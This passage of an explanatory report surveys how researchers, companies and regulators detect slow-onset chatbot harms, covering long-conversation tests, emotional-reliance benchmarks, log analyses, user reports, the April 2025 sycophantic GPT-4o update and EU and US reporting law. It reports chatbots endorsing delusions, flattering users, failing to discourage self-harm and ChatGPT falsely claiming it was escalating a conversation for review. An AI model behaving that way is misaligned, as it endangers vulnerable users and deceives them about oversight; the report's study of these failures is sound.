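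Salmani and Lewis checked whether this decline happened because the simulated user got better at applying pressure. They found that the user's messages tended to become milder while the replies kept getting worse. They suspect that earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. However, a mild message can still serve a harmful aim, and the study used only two requests and one classifier. It is also weak evidence about ordinary users, who are not trying to wear the model down.

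In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by working with real conversations. They obtained chat histories from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with their chatbot use, and selected 589 excerpts. They gave a new model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, and a second model checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

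Replies tended to get worse as Moore and colleagues included more of the earlier conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies, and in 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Imitation might explain part of this increase, since the added messages contain more examples of a chatbot behaving badly. But after the researchers accounted for that, another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero.

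Moore's test is better evidence about how models reply than about how those replies affect people. All 18 users had come to harm, so there is no comparison with people who got similar replies and were fine. The tested model's reply also never reached the user, whose next message answered a different chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation.

The test can also make newer models look better than they are. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour in 86 per cent of the selected replies. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same messages, it did so in 50 per cent. They had chosen these stretches because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. The later GPT-5.4's 16 per cent is a real improvement, but the fair comparison is with the 50 per cent from GPT-4o's second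 run.

Other teams simulate the distressed user too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots and found that mental-health risk typically built up over several turns and seldom came from a single catastrophic reply. Some of this build-up can come from the script. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), the simulated patient was instructed to start with everyday stress and move gradually towards requests that a chatbot should refuse. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the user's distress rises in stages over 16 turns. Failures late in such a conversation may be due as much to harder messages as to its length. To separate the two, researchers could send the same difficult message at turn 3 in some conversations and turn 18 in others.

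None of these studies followed users to find out whether people whose chatbots scored worse were worse off months later. They show that a model's conduct can deteriorate within a conversation, which is a good reason to test long ones. But a model can produce a hundred turns in minutes, which is too little time for the user's life to change.

### Tests that score emotional reliance

Some tests look for replies that might encourage dependence. OpenAI's emotional reliance test, for example, checks replies against the company's policies. Academic tests are similar. *INTIMA* (2025) consists of 368 prompts based on Reddit posts in which people described emotional bonds with AI companions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence, which it ran on ten models with both adult and teenage users in mind. That test's criteria include whether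 the model claims to have feelings, undermines the user's other relationships or encourages a child to keep secrets from their parents.

*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, using a simulated user trained on messages from real people. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. They would have done well on an overall score for empathy.

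All four tests grade what the model does. To show that a grade predicts dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with different grades and follow them. The nearest thing so far is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warmer chatbot seemed more like a friend but had no detectable effect on emotional health. A test that scored warmth would have correctly predicted the first result. Its warning about emotional health could have been a false alarm, or it could have been correct about a harm that takes longer than four weeks to appear, which the trial cannot rule out.

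### Classifiers that look for dependence in what users write

A classifier can instead read the user's side of the conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes what it should look for. The paper defines emotional reliance as how much someone turns to an AI for emotional support, and does not treat this as a problem in itself. Overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. Much of that definition concerns change over time, so a classifier that reads only one conversation is poorly suited to applying it.

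Researchers have also tried to estimate people's questionnaire scores from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues consider the results weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. A user who never mentions feeling lonely may still be lonely, and measures developed mainly in Western countries may be inaccurate for people from elsewhere.

If a classifier did agree well with a questionnaire on dependence, it would have the second level of evidence, a correlation across individuals, as extra heartbeats did before CAST. A developer might then train its chatbot to lower the classifier's score, and the chatbot might learn to change the subject whenever someone writes that they can't cope without it. Users would then express less dependence while remaining just as dependent. To rule this out, the developer would need a trial in which it changed the chatbot, measured the fall in the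 score, and later asked users about their dependence.

### Why simulated users are poor substitutes for people

If simulated users were realistic, they would remove the need for a long wait, since a computer can run a year of conversations in a day. But comparisons with real people are discouraging even for short tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the AI agent made a mistake. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

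In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

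Errors build up over longer simulations because each event the model invents becomes part of the history from which it writes the next one. If every simulated day had a 1 per cent chance of an unrealistic turn that later days built on, 55 per cent of simulations would still be realistic after 60 days, but under 3 per cent after a year.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that repeating the full character description during a conversation keeps a simulated user more consistent, but warns that "stability is not validity", because a character can be consistently wrong. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a 60-day simulation with more meaningful chains of events and less repetition than four simpler methods produced. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those from rival systems.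 But a coherent story or a convincing interview is not evidence that real patients would develop in the same way.

*UserArena* (2026) uses a stricter check. It compares simulated shoppers with the recorded behaviour of real ones, and tests whether a simulator reproduces the effect of a real change in shop policy on customers. A simulator of chatbot users would need to pass a similar test, for instance by reproducing the results of a loneliness trial that was not in its training data. This is harder than for shopping because shops record every purchase, while nobody routinely records loneliness.

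Even a simulator that passed might miss a new kind of harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that simulations have little ability to reveal risks absent from the model's training data. A simulator trained on everything farmers had written by 1888 would probably have wrongly predicted many more good harvests at Woburn.

A language model simulating a programmer does not get worse at programming because an assistant does the work. If the character's skills decline, the decline comes from the designers' instructions or from descriptions of such declines in the model's training data, so the result reflects an assumption rather than showing that the harm occurs.

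### When an early measure deserves trust

The most important condition is that, in several long randomised trials, treatments that changed the early measure also changed the later outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as it has early measures. The trials should also be large. In a small trial, one group may happen to contain lonelier people, who will score higher both early and late. Across many small trials, these chance differences make the early measure seem to predict the effect of treatment even if no treatment had any effect. One remedy is to split each trial in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

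Those trials need to resemble the new case. The experts in Sigerson's workshop generally agreed that an index works only for the class of experiment it was based on, so one based on notification changes could be very misleading about ranking changes. An early measure that worked for a text chatbot used for homework would need new evidence before anyone relied on it for a voice companion that remembers its users.

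It also matters where the harm would first appear. Online platforms often struggle to find a better predictor than an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as using activity in the first week to predict activity at six months. This works when the effect begins early but fails when a buffer delays it. At Woburn, ten good harvests did not predict the later ones, and soil pH would have been a better guide. For skills, this favours testing people unassisted over counting their finished work, although researchers have not yet established how well a result at three months predicts one at two years.

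A measure becomes less trustworthy once people are trying to improve it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Developers can limit this problem by keeping some measures out of training and product targets, and by running a few long experiments to check that the link still holds.

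The tests of long conversations and emotional reliance do not yet meet these conditions, but a bad result is still a useful warning. If a model begins to endorse delusions after 300 messages, its developer has good reason to fix it without waiting for a trial to show how many users were harmed. A good score does not justify concluding that months of use are safe, because nobody has shown that people who use high-scoring models do better.

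## What can conversation logs and user reports show after release?

Once a model is released, evaluators can study how people actually use it instead of relying on simulated users. Companies hold records of conversations, people who believe a chatbot harmed them can report it, and outsiders can ask the model the same questions every week to see whether its answers change. This kind of monitoring needs no recruited participants, so it can cover far more people than a trial and continue for years.

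### What a week of Claude conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which occurs when people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when Claude confirms a delusion or a user lets it decide every step of a romance.

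To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation severe when people rated it moderate and still be counted as agreeing with them.

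Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot's 100 million daily conversations would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

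In conversations where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the user sought confirmation, received it and built on it. When users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, the pattern was more often stable.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether 76 severe conversations came from 76 people or from one. Like a release test that grades each session separately, it can miss a pattern spread over many conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people who had experienced delusional spirals. They exchanged about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of 250 conversations each, and the median conversation had only 14 messages.

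Logs also contain little evidence of what people do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues searched for users who mentioned acting on a false belief, or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with users' values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot. Someone who disappears from the logs may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital. To find out which, the company would have to survey a random sample of users, including people who had left.

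### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share they classified as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

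The trend could still come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Fifty are worrying, and another 500 are rated because the model made a technical mistake. If a better model halves those mistakes and nothing else changes, the worrying share rises from 5 per cent (50 of 1,000) to 6.7 per cent (50 of 750), although the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

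Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that people became more willing to reveal their problems, but they do not attribute the increase to any single cause. It coincided with the release of two new Claude models, though it built up over several months instead of jumping on the release date.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations on average, so approval ratings would not have revealed the risk.

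### OpenAI's weekly shares

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for users instead of conversations. It estimates the share of people active in a given week whose messages show certain warning signs. Platformer converted these shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
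|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of these people would have been in crisis without it.

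The counts also include false alarms, which OpenAI accepts in order to find more of the real cases. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 0.07 per cent of all users, and over 40 per cent of those flags will be false alarms. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the published share will fall by about a fifth, to 0.055 per cent, even though just as many users are in crisis.

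A weekly share also doesn't show how long people stay in difficulty. Over a year, signs of attachment could affect anywhere from 0.15 per cent of a stable group of users, if the same people show them every week, to nearly 8 per cent, if different people do each week. OpenAI could find out where the figure falls by following accounts over time, and could then check whether the signs become more common the longer people use ChatGPT.

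The October figures do not establish a trend, and OpenAI warns that later ones may not be comparable because its definitions and tools will change. It reported that a model update had reduced guideline-breaking replies by 65 to 80 per cent, but that figure measures the model's conduct rather than changes in users. So do the new tests described in OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, from February 2026, which simulate long conversations. To measure a trend in users, the company could run one classifier over stored conversations from several dates, much as scientists at Rothamsted reanalysed old soil. It would have to keep a sample of very private conversations for years, and users might reasonably object.

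### What 185 reports can establish

People can report some of what logs miss if they know where to send the report. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the million-word chat history of Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review.

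The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collects reports through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports received between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the beliefs. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

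Reports from relatives are valuable because people in the middle of a delusion often don't recognise it. Loss of insight was much more common in relatives' reports than in first-hand ones. But relatives may be more likely to report severe cases, so the two kinds of report may describe different kinds of episode.

These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows what share of affected people filled in the form. The 185 reports would represent 370 people if half had done so, and 185,000 if one in 1,000 had. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis or compare the reports with similar people who had not used a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning signal and do not claim to estimate prevalence or show causation.

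The timing is suggestive at best. Morrin and colleagues take the median chatbot use of 12 months as a sign that risk may emerge over sustained use. But only 64 reports gave a length of use, and the median would mean little if unharmed users had typically used chatbots for as long. Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025, but more people were using chatbots by then, and anyone harmed later had less time to report it before the data ended.

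Hospital records don't depend on people choosing to fill in a form, but they miss anyone who never seeks treatment. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61 per cent of the cases linked to AI involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This figure is evidence of a special risk only if first episodes are less common among the centre's other psychosis patients.

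### Finding groups that report too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a test that an evaluator can update with every new report. The evaluator needs to know each group's share of all users, and checks whether the group's share of reports is more than β times that share. For example, if teenagers make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users and the evaluator sets β at 2, the test looks for evidence that teenagers send more than 20 per cent of the reports.

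One version of the test works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary £1 and bets each time that the next report will come from a teenager. In a simplified form, the money grows by 40 per cent if it does and shrinks by 10 per cent if it doesn't. If teenagers send exactly 20 per cent of reports, the evaluator can expect to break even, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The chance of ever turning £1 into £200 is then at most one in 200, however many reports arrive. An evaluator who tests ten groups this way, and raises an alarm for any group whose £1 reaches £200, therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

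If teenagers actually send 40 per cent of the reports, the money grows by about 7 per cent per report on average and reaches £200 after roughly 75 reports. In the full method, the evaluator adjusts the size of the bets as evidence comes in.

A group can trigger an alarm by reporting more often, even if it isn't harmed more often. Dai and colleagues show that if a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and it sends at most *b* times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β at 2 and *b* at 1.25, teenagers' risk would be at least 1.6 times the average. However, the evaluator has to estimate *b* from other evidence, and it could rise suddenly if a news story prompts worried parents to write in.

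Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they had arrived, across 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the tests identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version, and would have raised an alarm between 22 February and 28 March 2021. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, whereas with a chatbot someone would first have to notice a type of harm and define it.

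The test compares groups, so it will miss a harm that affects everyone equally. But evaluators can define groups by anything they record, including how long people have used the chatbot. If people with more than two years' use made up 15 per cent of users but sent 40 per cent of the reports about dependence, evaluators would have good reason to suspect slow onset. These users may also report more because they use the chatbot more or know better how to complain.

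Even an ideal reporting system would miss harm that people don't notice, such as a gradual loss of skill.

### The update of April 2025

Knowing when a model changed can help identify the cause of a harm. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

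OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks weakened other training that had limited sycophancy.

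Users noticed the problem within days and posted examples online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these posts were essential to discovering it, but that social media reveals only the kinds of problem that spread well there. A slight increase in flattery over six months probably wouldn't attract the attention that a funny or shocking reply does.

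The update's exact dates make it easier to tell whether it changed the model's replies. If a score for flattery jumps on 24 and 25 April and drops back on 28 and 29 April, the update is almost certainly the cause, because little else would start and stop on the same days. But people used the update for only about four days, so the comparison can't reveal harm that needs months of exposure. Like a short deactivation experiment, it would also miss harm that is slow to reverse.

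ChatGPT's memory also changed that month. From 10 April, it could draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated). Free users began to get a lighter version on 3 June. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that this happens generally. Morrin and colleagues mention both the update and the memory change as possible reasons for the cluster of reports in mid-2025, but a harm that began in May could be due to either, both or neither. Brooks's episode took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the update alone can't explain cases like his.

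OpenAI could partly separate the effects of the April memory feature from those of the sycophantic update because different people got them at different times. Search Engine Journal reported that the memory feature was not available in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and some other European countries. In late April, paying users in most of the world therefore had both, while free users and paying users in those countries had only the update.

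If the update caused harm by itself, warning signs should have risen in every group from 24 April. If memory caused the harm, the rise should have started on 10 April among paying users outside those countries, and in June among free users. If only the combination was harmful, the late-April rise should be limited to people who had both. An analyst would need to compare how each group changed. Morrin's 86 dated reports are far too few for this, but OpenAI's logs might be enough.

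Worrying conversations with Claude also became more common around June 2025, and OpenAI could not have changed Anthropic's model. Anthropic's own releases may have caused this, or people may have begun to confide more in chatbots generally. In the second case, part of the mid-2025 increase in reports about ChatGPT might have happened without either of OpenAI's changes.

### Asking the same questions every week

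Outsiders can't read company logs, but they can test the models. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that researchers should do this daily or weekly and keep the answers. Companies change models and their standing instructions, sometimes without announcing it, so nobody can find out later how last year's chatbot would have answered a question it wasn't asked at the time.

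The AI Watchman project, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), asks models questions about social issues every week and records when they refuse to answer. The questions come from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. In September 2025, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say that such a pattern may reflect a company decision but cannot prove it.

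Researchers could use the same approach for slow-onset harm by replacing the political questions with, say, 200 messages from users who express a delusion or say they no longer need their friends. They would send each message several times, because a model can answer the same message differently. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repeats. If a model endorses a particular delusion 30 per cent of the time, the rate measured from 20 replies will typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. Averaging over all 200 messages would reduce the typical error to under one point, but the researchers would have to pay for 4,000 replies a week.

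These tests also need to resemble what users experience. Testing the underlying model can give different results from testing the consumer app, as Anthropic's release tests showed. Personalisation is harder to reproduce. A new account has no stored memories, so it may get quite different answers to the same message than the account of someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years. Researchers could maintain test accounts with fixed histories, but these would represent only a few kinds of user.

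A dated record of a chatbot's answers can help explain harm found by other means, though it does not measure harm itself. If a panel study finds that users became lonelier from March 2027, researchers could check whether the chatbot's answers had begun, shortly before then, to discourage people from seeing their friends.

### Detecting a slow drift

Weekly scores vary by chance, so evaluators need a rule for when to investigate. Let *z*(*t*) be the score in week *t*, measured in standard deviations above its usual average, where the standard deviation is that of the usual week-to-week variation. A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever *z*(*t*) exceeds 3. If nothing has changed, this produces a false alarm about once in 740 weeks.

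The simple rule detects sudden, large changes well but small ones poorly. If the average rises permanently by 0.5 SD, a weekly score will exceed the threshold only when it is 2.5 SD above the new average. This takes about 161 weeks on average, or just over three years.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes sooner by carrying evidence over from earlier weeks. It starts at zero and follows the rule

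*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*).

The evaluator raises an alarm when *S*(*t*) exceeds a threshold, *h*. Subtracting *k* each week pulls the total down when nothing has changed. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem. With *k* at 0.25, eight weeks might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
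|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *z*(*t*) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total, *S*(*t*) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 3.20 |

No single score comes close to 3 SD, but the total keeps climbing because most of the scores are above average.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* is half the size of the change the evaluator wants to detect, so 0.25 suits a rise of 0.5 SD. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average time until an alarm:

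(*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the true rise minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. With *h* at 8 and no rise, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives about 738 weeks between false alarms, almost the same as the simple rule. With a rise of 0.5 SD, Δ is 0.25 and the average delay is about 29 weeks, compared with 161.

The simple rule detects a sudden jump of 3 SD slightly faster than the CUSUM, taking two weeks on average instead of about three. An evaluator can run both, but this roughly doubles the number of false alarms. A gradual drift takes longer to detect than a sudden jump. If the average rose by 0.01 SD every week, the CUSUM would take about 65 weeks to reach its threshold, ignoring chance variation.

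If evaluators track 421 topics and each topic produces one false alarm every 738 weeks, they should expect a false alarm about every two weeks across all topics. Raising *h* to 16 would reduce the rate to about one every two years, but detecting a rise of 0.5 SD would then take about 61 weeks.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the usual average and that one week's chance variation does not affect the next. A news event that influences answers for a month would cause extra false alarms. If a harm was already growing when the evaluator measured the usual average, that average would include part of the harm.

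When an alarm sounds, the last week in which the total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. The evaluator can then look for a model update around that date.

Evaluators can apply the same rule to measurements of people, such as a monthly unassisted test taken by a new random sample of users, to detect changes in users that a chart of the model's answers can't show. A lasting fall of 0.5 SD in the monthly average would take about 29 months to detect. Testing four times as many people would halve the chance variation in that average, so the same fall would count as 1 SD. With *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 4.77, the average delay would then be about ten months, with false alarms no more frequent than before.

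## What must companies monitor by law, and who sees the data?

AI companies could run all these checks on their own products, but few laws require them to look for slow-onset harm. Most existing rules require companies to report incidents, such as a death or the theft of a model. If a million people each became slightly lonelier over two years, a company would have no incident to report. The test for each rule is therefore whether it would reveal a harm that involves no single incident.

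### Europe's monitoring duties

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name ("providers") to monitor the system after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Both duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or decide who gets a loan, and AI in some regulated products. Ordinary chatbots and companion apps mostly fall outside this category.

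In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
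| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general August 2026 date unchanged. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying from that date to AI in certain regulated products. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether the two articles bind anyone before then. Systems already on sale when those rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

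Article 72 at least covers the right length of time. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. But data on the system's performance may not reveal changes in the people who use it. An exam-marking system could stay accurate for ten years while the teachers who rely on it forget how to mark, and the provider's data would show no problem. The Act also requires providers to use monitoring data to look for new risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A conscientious provider might therefore test the teachers too, although Article 72 does not require it.

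### Does gradual harm count as a "serious incident"?

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider usually has 15 days from becoming aware of an incident to report it, but only ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted.

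The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets harm to health fairly broadly, including both chronic disease and psychological disease that is serious enough to interfere with daily life. Depression that developed over two years could therefore qualify.

The word "incident" is a bigger obstacle. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or downtime. That description doesn't cover a chatbot that works exactly as its developer intended and gradually takes the place of a user's friends.

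The draft's causal test is also hard to meet. It requires that the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the incident. In the earlier example, AI use raises the share of people with depression from 2.28 to 2.56 per cent, so the extra cases make up only 11 per cent of the total. Any particular depressed user would probably have been depressed anyway. AI would generally have to more than double the risk before it became the probable cause in a typical case, so a provider could review every case separately and report none.

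Gradual harm fits better under fundamental rights. The Commission's examples there include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Both harms are patterns across many decisions, so an investigator might detect them only in the totals. The draft therefore accepts statistical evidence of discrimination, but it has no similar example for health.

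The draft could have used a broader definition, which it quotes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the use of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to groups of people. Under that wording, years of ordinary use could count even if nothing malfunctioned. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD uses the same definition in its common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark.

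The AI Act does refer to gradual harm elsewhere. The recital explaining its ban on certain manipulative systems mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time", a phrase that does not appear in the definition of a serious incident.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models, and the Act has separate rules for the most powerful of these. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, providers of these most powerful models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The definition of a serious incident is the same, so the same difficulties arise.

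Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code counts harm to mental health as harm to health. It also suggests ways of monitoring models in use, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. But the only risks every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must look for other large-scale risks too, but whether a company adds emotional dependence to its list is largely up to the company.

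The public may never see the reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that they go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

### American laws on frontier models and companion chatbots

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, is the clearest example of a law that misses slow-onset harms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53's thresholds are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, and that it is framed around "a single incident". The law has no provision for adding up smaller harms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

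California's SB 243 is more relevant to slow-onset harms. Since January 2026 it has applied to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish the data.

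This yearly count does not depend on any single incident, so a slow rise could show up in it. But the law does not require operators to report how many people used the chatbot. If a company's referrals rose from 10,000 one year to 15,000 the next while its users doubled from 10 million to 20 million, the rate would have fallen from 1 per 1,000 users to 0.75. The count would also rise if the company got better at recognising distress. And since it covers only suicidal crises, it would not reflect years of growing dependence unless they ended in one.

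Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 went further, requiring providers of humanlike chatbots to assess how dependent users were and to intervene in cases of addiction. Such a rule addresses a gradual harm directly, but providers would need a valid measure of dependence, which researchers have not yet established.

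Many countries have no reporting rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on who must report a serious incident, to whom, when, and what the penalty is for not reporting. It recorded 27 provisions, some of them only recommendations, and 78 absences.

### Reporting a change in a rate

Gomez and colleagues call harms such as psychological damage from chatbots "standing conditions", because they continue at a low level across a large population without a clear start or end. They tested their own rules for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. The rules worked well for sudden, severe events, but they caught psychological harm to ChatGPT users only because one rule allows assessors to group many minor cases with a common cause. Even then, the harm did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of their quantified scale.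 The test was small, and the researchers chose and judged the cases themselves, but it does show the difficulty with continuing harm, which escalation rules would either flag constantly or leave unreported.

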